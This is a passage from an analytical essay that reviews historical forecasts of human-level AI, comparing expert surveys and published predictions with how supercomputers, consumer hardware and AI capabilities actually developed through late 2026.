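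McCarthy may once have been more hopeful. Muehlhauser quotes Moravec's claim that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade, but Moravec wrote this 25 years later, so it is weak evidence of what McCarthy believed then. By the 1970s McCarthy was joking about how much genius the problem required, which Moravec remembered as two Newtons and three Einsteins. Guillén Torres's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence* quotes a 1978 version with 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects.

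Chess programs had reached grandmaster level, but Deep Blue did many millions of times as much computation as a human player. McCarthy took this to mean that brute force was hiding its designers' lack of understanding of how people play. People split a position into parts, study each, and then consider how the parts affect one another, while chess programs treated the position as a whole. The same weakness made programs for the board game Go play very poorly. He expected programmers who understood these mechanisms to match human players with far less computing power.

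In slides for a talk, McCarthy (2004) denied that AI had any equivalent of Moore's law. On when human-level AI would arrive, he wrote, "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." He did not expect the next thousandfold increase in computer speed or bigger neural networks to be enough. He listed abilities that programs still lacked, such as revising their own concepts without human help and reasoning about things with no exact definition, like the rocks that belong to Mount Everest. He offered ideas for achieving these abilities but thought his ideas were probably insufficient too.

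Neither McCarthy nor Moravec could prove whether old computers were fast enough, because nobody had written the program that would settle the question. The need for new ideas doesn't rule out every estimate either. "Five to 500 years" is a rough estimate, running from 2009 to 2504. If each doubling of the wait within that range is equally likely, the median is 50 years, or 2054.

### How the software interval sets the date

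Each stage in Solomonoff's scheme depends on the one before it, so their uncertainties add up. The range for milestone E is 54 years wide, and 49 of those years come from uncertainty about when the general theory would be developed. If he had assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, he would have projected that his ten thousand machines would cost $100 million in 2000 instead of 2025. But if the theory were not developed until 2035, there would be no program to run on them in either year.

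In Bostrom's estimate, hardware and neuroscience advance in parallel, so human-level AI can't arrive until both are ready. The table shows the earliest year both would be ready if neuroscience took thirty or sixty years instead of his fifteen.

| Hardware available to researchers | Neuroscience takes 15 years (2012) | 30 years (2027) | 60 years (2057) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004: lower brain figure, annual doubling, no delay | 2012 | 2027 | 2057 |
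| 2024: upper figure, 18-month doubling, no delay | 2024 | 2027 | 2057 |
| 2034: upper figure, 18-month doubling, ten-year delay | 2034 | 2034 | 2057 |

If neuroscience takes 15 years, changing the hardware assumptions moves the date by 22 years. If neuroscience takes 30 years, the date moves by only seven, and if it takes 60, the date doesn't change. The thousandfold disagreement about the brain's computing power therefore matters only if the software arrives fairly soon.

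None of these forecasters had measured how fast the software was improving. Solomonoff described his range of 1 to 50 years as what he felt was possible. Waltz based his twenty years of learning on human childhood, though a machine might learn faster or slower than a person. He also thought it difficult to extrapolate from the field's progress so far. Later forecasters did not all have better data, but some stated their uncertainty more clearly. According to AI Impacts, in 2015 the machine learning specialist Richard Sutton estimated a 50% chance that the software would follow within a decade of sufficient hardware, and a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040.

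In 2013, Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen estimated the wait for human-level AI from the age of the field alone. AI Impacts reports that they took the field to be about 60 years old and got a median of about 60 more years until a clear sign that human-level AI was imminent. In a simple version of this approach, if a field has gone t years without success, the chance that success is at least s more years away is t/(t + s), so the median wait equals the time already spent.

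When applied in 1985, 29 years after the Dartmouth workshop, the rule gives a median year of 2014, with a 10% chance of success by 1988 and a 10% chance that the wait would last beyond 2246. The chance of success within 50 years, Solomonoff's maximum, is 63%, so he would have needed further evidence to treat 50 years as the limit.

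## What surveys and collections of forecasts show

Solomonoff's range of 1 to 50 years was one person's estimate. Later investigators used surveys and collections of published forecasts to find out what researchers expected as a group. Surveys also reach people who would never have published a date.

### Michie's survey of 1972

The earliest known survey took place in 1972. Donald Michie, a machine-intelligence researcher at the University of Edinburgh, reported it in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). He described the respondents as 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to the field. They estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system "exhibiting intelligence at adult human level", apparently choosing from 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50 years. Michie wrote that such predictions had no objective basis, so he could only record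 samples of opinion.

Michie printed the answers to his survey as a graph. Muehlhauser took the percentages from a table that other researchers published in 1973. In that table, 27% of respondents expected machines with adult-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives 18%, 19% and 25%, but these add up to only 62%, so they are probably numbers of people. As shares of 62 people, they come to 29%, 31% and 40%, close to the 1973 table. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that almost all the respondents expected it to take more than 20 years, but the figure was closer to three quarters.

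The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted that this was longer than in almost all later surveys, where the median was usually 30 to 40 years. She also noted that the answer options were far apart, so someone who would have said 35 years may have picked 50. If the answers in the middle group were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014.

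Either figure suggests that not everyone in early AI expected quick success. But by 1972 the field had faced sixteen years of difficulties since the Dartmouth workshop, so the survey can't show what researchers thought in 1957 or 1960. Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on the question conducted before 2005.

### The collection of 95 public forecasts

For decades without surveys, researchers had to rely on published predictions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute, commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature from 1950 onward. They found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed these 95 in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*.

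Stuart Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year by these rules:

- For a range, he took the midpoint.
- For a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- For a group of experts, he took the median answer.
- For a forecast of only partial AI, or of superintelligent AI, he used the date unchanged.

Phrases such as "within thirty years" required judgement because they could mean a range or an end date. The collection counted each group as one forecast, so all of Michie's respondents together counted the same as a single journalist's remark. Grace found that the collection apparently included Michie's survey twice, the second time under the names of the researchers who had reprinted its results.

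Armstrong and Sotala noticed that many forecasters relied on their feelings, while others expected AI once computers matched some property of the brain. They cite a 1994 newsgroup posting by Dani Eder as an example of a forecast based on neurons or synapses. The posting may be the source of the unattributed estimate of 21 years, which is also from 1994, but they do not give the date Eder predicted.

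### Experts, non-experts and failed forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala had reason to expect poor forecasts before they looked at the predicted dates. Research on expert judgement shows that people do best when they make similar judgements repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Human-level AI is a single event, and most people who forecast it get no feedback for decades.

The study classed 62 of the forecasts as expert, meaning the forecaster worked in AI, software or a related field, and 33 as non-expert. The experts' dates were often fifty years apart. This is the study's strongest evidence that the forecasts are unreliable, because when dates differ by that much, most of them must be far off whatever happens.

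Twenty-one of the expert forecasts (34%) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala saw no difference between the two groups and suspected that both used similar psychological shortcuts. But samples this small could hide a true difference of about 25 percentage points. Journalists may also repeat dates they hear from experts, which would make the groups look alike even if the experts knew more. Armstrong and Sotala also acknowledged that two groups can favour the same time horizons without being equally accurate.

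The third comparison was with 15 forecasts that had already failed by 2012. Their horizons looked much like those of the other forecasts, from which Armstrong and Sotala inferred that current forecasters might be making the same mistakes. This comparison is weak because a forecast could fail by 2012 only if its date had passed, so one made in 1990 for 2020 could not be in the failed group. The 15 were also part of the 95, so the study partly compared the collection with itself.

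### AI Impacts' re-analysis

AI Impacts later cleaned the collection. It removed survey summaries, duplicates, repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, entries that were not about general AI, and entries collected in a biased way. It also added some missing forecasts, leaving a total of 65.

AI Impacts read the forecasts in two ways, as the last year in which human-level AI is less likely than not and as the first year in which it is more likely than not. The medians were 2033 and 2037. Both averages were 2067, higher than the medians because a few forecasts were for the distant future. Armstrong's coding, which gives each forecast a single year, has a median of 2030 both before and after the data cleaning.

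The six forecasts from before 1980 were unusually optimistic. All of them predicted human-level AI in less than 30 years, the median for the collection. If each forecast had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so by chance 1.6% of the time. That calculation treats the six as independent, but the early forecasters knew one another's work and drew on the same few programs.

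Across the whole collection, horizons hardly changed over time. The correlation between the year of a forecast and its horizon was 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. AI Impacts also compared forecasts made before 2000 with later ones. The share expecting human-level AI within any given number of years differed between the two groups by no more than about 15 percentage points. With only 18 early forecasts and 41 later ones, the gap would have to be about 38 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a substantial difference between the groups could go undetected.

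Despite the overall similarity, forecasts also differed greatly between professions. The table gives each group's median estimate of the year from which human-level AI would be more likely than not to exist. "AGI researchers" are those who work directly on artificial general intelligence.

| Forecasts made | AGI researchers | Other AI researchers | Futurists | Others | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
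| Before 2000 | None | 1988 | 2031 | 2036 | 2024 |
| From 2000 on | 2033 | 2051 | 2030 | 2101 | 2042 |

The median for AI researchers moved 63 years later, while the median for futurists stayed almost the same. The earlier AI researchers mostly wrote decades before the futurists, which explains much of the difference between their medians, 1988 and 2031. Each median comes from at most 16 people, and some from only a handful.

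Muehlhauser estimated that about 70% of the 65 forecasts come from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The forecasts are therefore not 65 separate opinions, and the collection is better evidence about those three groups than about everyone who thought about AI.

### Do people forecast AI within their own lifetimes?

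In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, proposed the Maes-Garreau law, which he named after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. According to the law, people tend to predict that an exciting technology will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time for them to benefit. For AI, the suggested motive is the forecaster's hope that it will save them from death.

If the law held, older forecasters would give much shorter horizons. A 30-year-old who expected to live to 80 would put human-level AI about 50 years away, and a 70-year-old would put it about ten years away. But AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and horizon (-0.017), so age accounts for only about 0.03% of the variation in horizons.

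A few very distant dates can distort a correlation, but Armstrong and Sotala reached the same conclusion by another method. For 55 forecasts, they compared the predicted date with the estimated year of the forecaster's death. Only 12 of the dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death, before or after. This doesn't rule out a mild preference for dates the forecaster will live to see, but such a preference should also make older forecasters predict shorter waits, and the correlation shows almost no sign of this.

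### Surveys since 2005

Surveys became common enough after 2005 to compare with the published statements. AI Impacts (2015) counted about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, but 888 of them came from one informal online poll and only 65 were made outside of surveys. Most of the surveys had medians between 2040 and 2050. Many were small, including two with 21 and 26 respondents listed in AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*.

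Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science, and to give the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median years were 2022, 2040 and 2075, excluding respondents who answered "never". That was the answer of 4% of respondents to the 50% question and 16.5% to the 90% question.

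Only 170 of the 549 people invited replied, and the groups replied at very different rates:

| Group | Invited | Replied | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in two AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 2040 |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI | 88 | 43 | 2048 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | About 250 | 26 | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 2050 |

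The AGI group made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who replied, and it had the earliest median. The overall figure of 2040 therefore depends heavily on who replied. 2050 is a better guide to what mainstream AI researchers thought, though it is based on only 55 replies.

The survey also asked which kinds of research would contribute most. Respondents could pick several, and 48% chose cognitive science while 37% chose faster computing hardware. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant relationship between these choices and the dates people gave.

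### Why surveys give later dates than statements

AI Impacts compared seven survey results with public statements by similar kinds of people and concluded that the surveys give dates roughly a decade later. The survey results came from polls of participants by conference organisers, Kruel's interviews, an online poll by Bruce Klein, and a survey by William Bainbridge.

| Survey | Median in similar people's statements | Survey median | Difference in years |
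|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |
| AI@50, 2006 | 2051 to 2062 | 2056 | Within range |
| Klein, 2007 | 2030 to 2062 | 2050 | Within range |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | 2033 to 2062 | 2050 | Within range |
| Kruel's AI researchers, 2011–2012 | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
| Kruel's AGI researchers, 2011–2012 | 2033 | 2031 | -2 |

The most likely reason for the gap is that people choose whether to make a public statement, while a survey also asks people who would not have made one. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has exciting news and perhaps a cause to promote, so they have more reason to publish a forecast than someone who expects it in 2150, and an editor has more reason to print it. The same pattern is sharper in the early 1970s. All six forecasters from before 1980 in the cleaned collection predicted human-level AI in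 less than 30 years, while about two fifths of Michie's respondents expected to wait more than 50.

The size of the gap is uncertain. If we take the midpoint wherever the table gives a range, the average difference is about six years and the median is four. Without Bainbridge's survey, which had 26 respondents, the average falls below four. But the comparison may understate the gap, because surveys usually ask for the year by which AI is 50% likely, while the collection records the year a person stated. Someone who says there will be AI by 2060 may think it more likely than not by 2040.

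Surveying AI researchers corrects for who speaks in public, but the results are still skewed because people who expect early success are more likely to go into AI. AI Impacts judged that this makes AI experts underestimate the wait, possibly by decades, and that the effect is stronger among AGI researchers.

### How the question affects the date

AI@50 was a conference at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1956 workshop. Participants voted on the earliest date at which machines would simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 who voted, 23 expected this within 50 years, 50 said it would take longer, and 50 said it would never happen. In another vote that day, 51 of 110 voters expected people to understand the architecture of the brain well enough to simulate human thought within 50 years. People who thought a machine could do a job but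 doubted that it could have feelings or awareness may have given less optimistic answers to the first question because of the word "every".

At the AGI-09 conference, the same 21 people gave median dates of 2030 for an AI that could pass a school exam for nine-year-olds, 2040 for one that could pass the Turing test (based on Turing's imitation game), and 2045 for one that could do Nobel-level research. The first and last dates are only fifteen years apart. If they were right, a machine that could pass the exam would already be close to the highest human achievements, much as Good supposed in 1962.

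Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. According to AI Impacts' *Predictions of Human-Level AI Timelines*, respondents tend to give earlier dates when they are given a probability and asked for a year than when they are given a year and asked for a probability. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such differences in framing shift forecasts by 10 to 15 years for a single definition. This shift is at least as large as the gap between surveys and public statements.

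Asking forecasters to assume that human-level AI will arrive would also make their median date earlier. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that it arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050. The chance of arrival by 2050 is 40% (0.8 × 0.5), so without the assumption, the forecaster's median year is later than 2050.

### Current survey medians

In 2023 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed AI researchers on when machines would outperform people at every task. Sarma and colleagues report a median of 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. Respondents gave a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour, compared with 2164 in the earlier survey. Automating all jobs also requires employers to adopt the machines, but it is hard to see why that should take another 69 years once machines do every task better, so many respondents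 probably did not reconcile their two answers.

This was still the most recent large survey of experts in early 2026, when Sarma and colleagues compared it with other sources. Prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power had central estimates in the 2030s, so the survey's estimate was among the later ones.

### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. Taken literally, this means that forecasts typically put it about twenty years ahead, and that the expected date gets one year later every year.

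The published forecasts support the claim that the predicted wait stays the same over time better than the claim that it is about twenty years. In the cleaned collection, forecasts made before and after 2000 had similar horizons, but the median was 30 years. In Armstrong and Sotala's analysis, 16 to 25 years was a popular choice, but only a third of the experts chose it. One explanation for the cluster is that predicting a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work seem relevant, and the prediction can't be proved wrong before the researcher retires. This can't be tested with the data, because a table of dates doesn't show whether a guess was honest or chosen for convenience.

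The surveys fit the joke less well.

| Answers collected | Respondents | Median year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Michie's computer scientists | 1992 to 2022 | 20 to 50 |
| 2006 | AI@50 participants | After 2056 | More than 50 |
| 2009 | AGI-09 participants | 2040 | 31 |
| 2011 | Winter Intelligence participants | 2050 | 39 |
| 2012–2013 | Müller and Bostrom's four groups | 2040 | 27 or 28 |
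| 2022 | AI researchers | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | 2047 | 24 |

The median forecast among the AGI researchers whom Kruel interviewed was about twenty years ahead, as in the joke, but most other survey medians from before 2023 were at least 27 years ahead. The 2023 median was 24 years ahead because researchers had moved the expected date 13 years earlier within a year, rather than postponing it as in the joke. The longer-term change is closer to the joke, since the median moved seven years later, from 2040 to 2047, in the ten or so years between Müller and Bostrom's survey and the 2023 one. Small movements in the table mean little because the respondents and definitions changed from one survey to the next, but the drop from 38 years to 24 between 2022 and 2023 is harder to dismiss.

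A constant horizon would not by itself prove that forecasters were careless. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will keep giving a median of 20 years until it arrives. But in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, that person would have seen only a 14% chance that human-level AI would still not have arrived by 2012, the year of Armstrong and Sotala's study. By then, they should have suspected that their yearly figure was too high and given a longer horizon.

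## What had happened by the forecast dates

Most of the supercomputer forecasts came true, some years ahead of the forecast date. Forecasts of brain-scale computers for $1,000 have a mixed record. Human-level AI had not arrived by any of the forecast dates that have passed.

### Supercomputers

The TOP500 project has ranked the world's fastest computers since 1993. It times them on Linpack, a program that solves a very large set of equations using 64-bit numbers. A computer's measured speed is lower than its theoretical peak, the speed it would reach if every processor always ran at full speed.

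*Mind Children* puts the brain's computing power at 10<sup>13</sup> (10 trillion) operations per second. Supercomputers reached that figure about two years earlier in peak speed than in measured speed. ASCI White, an IBM machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had a peak of 12.3 trillion (TOP500, 2003). It first topped the TOP500 ranking in November 2000, but its measured speed was 4.9 trillion then and 7.2 trillion in 2001, according to the profile *ASCI White*. Japan's Earth Simulator reached a measured speed of 35.86 trillion in June 2002, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004*. Cochrane and Pearson of BT had expected computers this fast in 2004.

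Moravec also forecast a price of $10 million by 2010. GCN (2004) reported that computers near the top of the ranking typically cost $25 million to $200 million, but that Virginia Tech had built one from Apple computers for $5.2 million. According to TOP500, it ran at 10.28 trillion operations per second and ranked third in November 2003. The forecast came true six years early and at about half the price.

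*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, dates the same milestone to 2008. That is six years later than TOP500's measurements show, or five if the computer's price is taken into account. Yudkowsky may have confused this milestone with another from June 2008, when IBM's Roadrunner became the first computer with a measured speed above 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

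The table gives the dates for the larger brain figures as well.

| Brain figure, operations per second | First supercomputer above it on Linpack | Machine costing about $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> (Moravec, 1988) | Earth Simulator, 2002 | 2017 to 2020 |
| 10<sup>14</sup> (Moravec, 1998) | Blue Gene/L, 2005 | About 2020, with low-precision arithmetic |
| 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> (Kurzweil) | Tianhe-2, 2013 | Not by late 2026 |
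| 10<sup>17</sup> (Bostrom's upper figure) | Summit, 2018 | Not by late 2026 |

Moravec had expected supercomputers to reach 10<sup>14</sup> by about 2008, and Bostrom between 2004 and 2008. Bostrom's range of 2015 to 2024 for his upper figure was also right, even for the unrounded 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>, which Japan's Fugaku passed in 2020. The Independent's columnist suggested that a supercomputer might reach Kurzweil's figure as early as 2010, but the fastest computer that year was about eight times too slow. The columnist's other numbers implied 2013, which was the correct year.

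Progress has since slowed. The top measured speed doubled about every 12 months between November 2000 and June 2013. TOP500 (2026) ranked China's LineShine first in June 2026 with 2.198 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, so the top speed has doubled about every 26 months since 2013. Builders have also gained some of the speed by making computers bigger. LineShine draws 42 megawatts, compared with the Earth Simulator's 3.2.

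In November 2026 LineShine was still the fastest supercomputer, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), and 27 computers ran at 10<sup>17</sup> or more. The hundredth computer on the list ran at 2.3 × 10<sup>16</sup>, so at least a hundred supercomputers exceeded Kurzweil's figure for the brain.

These comparisons depend on the test. TOP500 also runs HPCG, a program that spends more of its time moving data in and out of memory. LineShine reaches only 2.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> on it, a hundredth of its Linpack speed, so on this test the world's fastest computer in 2026 had only just reached Kurzweil's figure.

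### Computers for $1,000

Most of the computing power in a fast home computer comes from its graphics card, so card makers' specifications and launch prices are the best guide here. The specifications list peak speeds, usually for 32-bit numbers, which are higher than the speeds Linpack measures.

Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that $1,000 would buy a trillion calculations per second in 2009. In 2008, AMD sold a $299 graphics card that could do this. Moravec predicted in 1988 that $1,000 would buy 10<sup>13</sup> calculations per second by 2030, which also came true early. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti passed that speed in 2017, at $699 for the card alone. Microsoft's Xbox Series X, a complete games console, passed it in 2020 for $499.

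Moravec's later figure of 10<sup>14</sup> (100 trillion), which he expected for $1,000 in the 2020s, is harder to score. Nvidia's RTX 3080 cost $699 in 2020 and could perform 119 trillion operations per second, but only on 16-bit numbers in the matrix multiplications that neural networks use. Its speed with 32-bit numbers was 30 trillion. The 16-bit figure seems fair, because Moravec based his estimate on finding edges and movements in camera images, which does not need high precision. In 2025, the RTX 5090 reached 105 trillion with 32-bit numbers for $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money, not including the rest of the computer.

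Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second by 2020, but the RTX 3080 was about 170 times too slow, even with 16-bit numbers. Yudkowsky's essay, paraphrasing Kurzweil in 2001, gives 2023 for the same milestone, but that year also passed without such a computer. The RTX 5090's advertised maximum is 3.35 × 10<sup>15</sup>, for 4-bit numbers, so it was still six times too slow at twice the price. Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 and 2020 required speed to double every nine months, but from AMD's card of 2008 to Nvidia's of 2020, 32-bit speed doubled about every two and a half years.

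The memory forecasts did no better. In 1992 Kurzweil expected a personal computer to hold 10<sup>14</sup> values in 2019. At one byte per value, that much working memory cost roughly $400,000 in 2019, although hard disks with the same capacity cost a little over $2,000. Waltz expected 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> bytes of memory to cost $20 million in 2017, when the actual price was around $300 million.

Cochrane's 1995 forecast that a supercomputer would store as much as a person by 2015 came true by most estimates. IBM's Sequoia, installed in 2012, had 1.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes of memory, about ten for each synapse in the brain. Sequoia's memory was still too small by a factor of 27 on Schwartz's much larger estimate, which Waltz used.

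### Carlsmith's range and the hardware verdicts

A forecast of the year in which computers reach a stated speed can come true even if that speed has little to do with the brain. To judge whether computers had matched the brain as well, we need an independent brain-compute estimate. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts in 2020 and compared four ways of making one:

- The mechanistic method estimates the operations needed to model the brain's neurons and synapses in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do.
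- The functional method scales up from a part of the brain whose job computers can already approximate, as Moravec did with the retina.
- The limit method starts from the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. This gives an upper bound.
- The communication method uses the rate at which signals travel between parts of the brain.

Carlsmith relied mainly on the mechanistic method, which produced his range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. He gave less weight to scaling up from the retina because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells also imply higher numbers. He did not vet estimates made by the communication method. He thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, and saw a chance of under 10% that more than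 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is needed.

These are estimates of how much computing is enough with the right software, and the minimum could be lower. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward low figures. He also assumed that a computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough, which LineShine's HPCG result shows is generous.

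His range makes little difference to the verdict for supercomputers. They matched the brain in 2002 by his lowest estimate, in 2008 if the figure is 10<sup>15</sup>, and in 2018 by his highest. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes a related study by Ajeya Cotra for Open Philanthropy. She assumed that AI would use computing power ten times less efficiently than the brain and so need 10<sup>16</sup>, a speed supercomputers reached in 2011.

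Whether a $1,000 computer has matched the brain depends on which figure in Carlsmith's range is right. One did between 2017 and 2020 if 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second is enough, but none had by late 2026 if the brain needs 10<sup>17</sup>. If it needs 10<sup>15</sup>, the answer depends on the numerical precision required. Nvidia advertised 1.8 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for a $999 card in 2025, but only with 4-bit numbers and only when the chip can skip half of them. Kurzweil's date of 2020 was therefore wrong by his own estimate of the brain's computing power, but may have been right by an estimate near the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

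The supercomputer rankings also leave out most of the computing power now used for AI. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that 96 large AI data centres had the equivalent of 15.8 million H100 chips in November 2026. One H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second with 16-bit numbers, which is roughly the processing power of one brain on Carlsmith's central estimate. The two largest sites had the equivalent of 2.1 million H100s between them, or about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, which exceeds even the figure that Carlsmith thought the brain was unlikely to need.

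### A simulation with as many synapses as the brain

Some forecasters counted the brain's connections, and in November 2012 a computer simulation came close to that count. Dharmendra Modha's group at IBM and researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used Sequoia, then the world's second-fastest computer, to simulate 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses. That was more than five times as many neurons as the brain has and about nine-tenths as many synapses.

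The simulation filled all 96 of Sequoia's racks and ran 1,542 times slower than real time, taking almost 26 minutes to simulate one second of activity. Sequoia's peak speed was 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, almost exactly Kurzweil's figure for the brain. Running the simulation in real time at the same efficiency would have taken about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, well above Carlsmith's range.

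The network showed no intelligence because the team had neither copied the strengths of the brain's connections, which no one knew, nor trained the network to do a task. IBM was testing a design for a new kind of chip. The simulated neurons were simplified units, grouped into two billion identical blocks of about 250 each. The researchers wrote in their report that they had not built a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain.

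That autumn, three researchers at the University of Toronto trained a far smaller network to recognise images, which IBM's simulation could not have done. Their network, AlexNet, had 60 million adjustable connection strengths and 650,000 artificial neurons, while IBM's simulation had about 800,000 times as many neurons. AlexNet learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories from 1.2 million labelled examples, using two graphics cards for less than a week. In the ImageNet image-recognition competition, its five best guesses missed the right answer 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

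### AI from 1967 to 2000

When Simon's ten years ran out in 1967, the best chess program was MIT's Mac Hack, which played in amateur tournaments and won some games. Deep Blue beat the world champion thirty years later. No computer had discovered and proved an important theorem by 1967 either. A program at Argonne National Laboratory produced a strong candidate in 1996 by proving the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1930s. Simon also predicted that machines would be able to do any human work by 1980, but they could not. That year, a computer manufacturer began using an expert system to configure its customers' orders.

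By 2000, Turing's date, computers could take dictation, produce rough translations of web pages and beat anyone at chess. An ordinary new PC had 64 or 128 megabytes of memory, about the 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits Turing had predicted, but his prediction that such machines would converse convincingly by then was wrong. The best chatbots matched the user's words against thousands of prepared replies, and judges in the annual Loebner Prize contest had little trouble telling them from people.

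In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy misled a third of the judges in five-minute conversations. Critics objected that the judges had excused its evasions because of its supposed age and poor English. A more convincing result came in 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran the test in Turing's original form. Interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Turing's forecast was about 25 years too early judging by the 2025 result, or 14 judging by the disputed 2014 one. Both errors are more than a quarter of the fifty years he forecast.

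### 2010 and 2012

By 2010, the year some readers give as Moravec's date for human-level AI, Google was testing self-driving cars on Californian roads with a person ready to take the wheel. The winning program in the first ImageNet competition was wrong more than a quarter of the time, even with five guesses per image. A robot at Berkeley learned to fold towels it had not seen before but took about 25 minutes for each. Cochrane and Pearson had expected home information systems to understand ordinary language in 2005, but Apple did not add its assistant Siri to the iPhone until 2011, and it handled only a few kinds of request.

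AlexNet made 2012 a turning point for research, but it could only label pictures. Kurzweil had forecast that a personal computer would be as fast as the brain that year, but only the largest supercomputers were that fast, even in theory. Bostrom had guessed that neuroscientists would by then know enough about how the brain learns to copy the process, but they did not. AlexNet instead used a training method from the 1980s with more data and faster chips.

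### 2015 and 2020

The unattributed 1994 estimate of 21 years and Pearson's forecast both reached their dates in 2015. By then, computers had become very good at a few separate tasks. A program from Google's DeepMind learned 49 Atari video games from the screen and the score, and on 29 of them it reached more than three-quarters of a professional tester's score. It had to learn each game from scratch, with a separate network. In October, DeepMind's AlphaGo, which could only play Go, beat the European champion. Computers had played Go very poorly when McCarthy wrote about them eight years earlier.

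Robots lagged further behind. At a DARPA contest in June 2015, several fell over while trying to open a door or get out of a car. The winner took almost 45 minutes to complete eight tasks, such as turning a valve and climbing a few steps, which a person could do in a few minutes. No system that year could have done an office job, let alone matched people in overall intelligence.

Even if the 1994 estimate is read as "about 21 years", which extends the deadline to 2020, it was still wrong. That year OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that wrote fluent paragraphs but often became incoherent or contradicted itself within a page. In his essay, Yudkowsky recalls that as a teenager in 1999 he had called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that would improve itself until it far surpassed people.

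### 2023

Vinge's thirty-year forecast period ended in 2023, by which time the most advanced AI systems were general-purpose rather than specialised. OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March, could write working programs, explain jokes and pass many professional exams. Like earlier models, it also produced confident-sounding falsehoods. In June a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT.

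GPT-4 could recall more facts than any one person, but it was not the greater-than-human intelligence that Vinge had in mind, because it could seldom finish a long piece of work. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures this ability with a task horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4's horizon at three and a half minutes.

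### Late 2026

The same table lists a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives a horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This is more than 250 times GPT-4's horizon.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it currently has too few tasks that long, so the last figure is only a lower bound. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Most of its tasks involve software, where a program can check the answer. The figures are also based on a 50% success rate, which would be unacceptable in most jobs.

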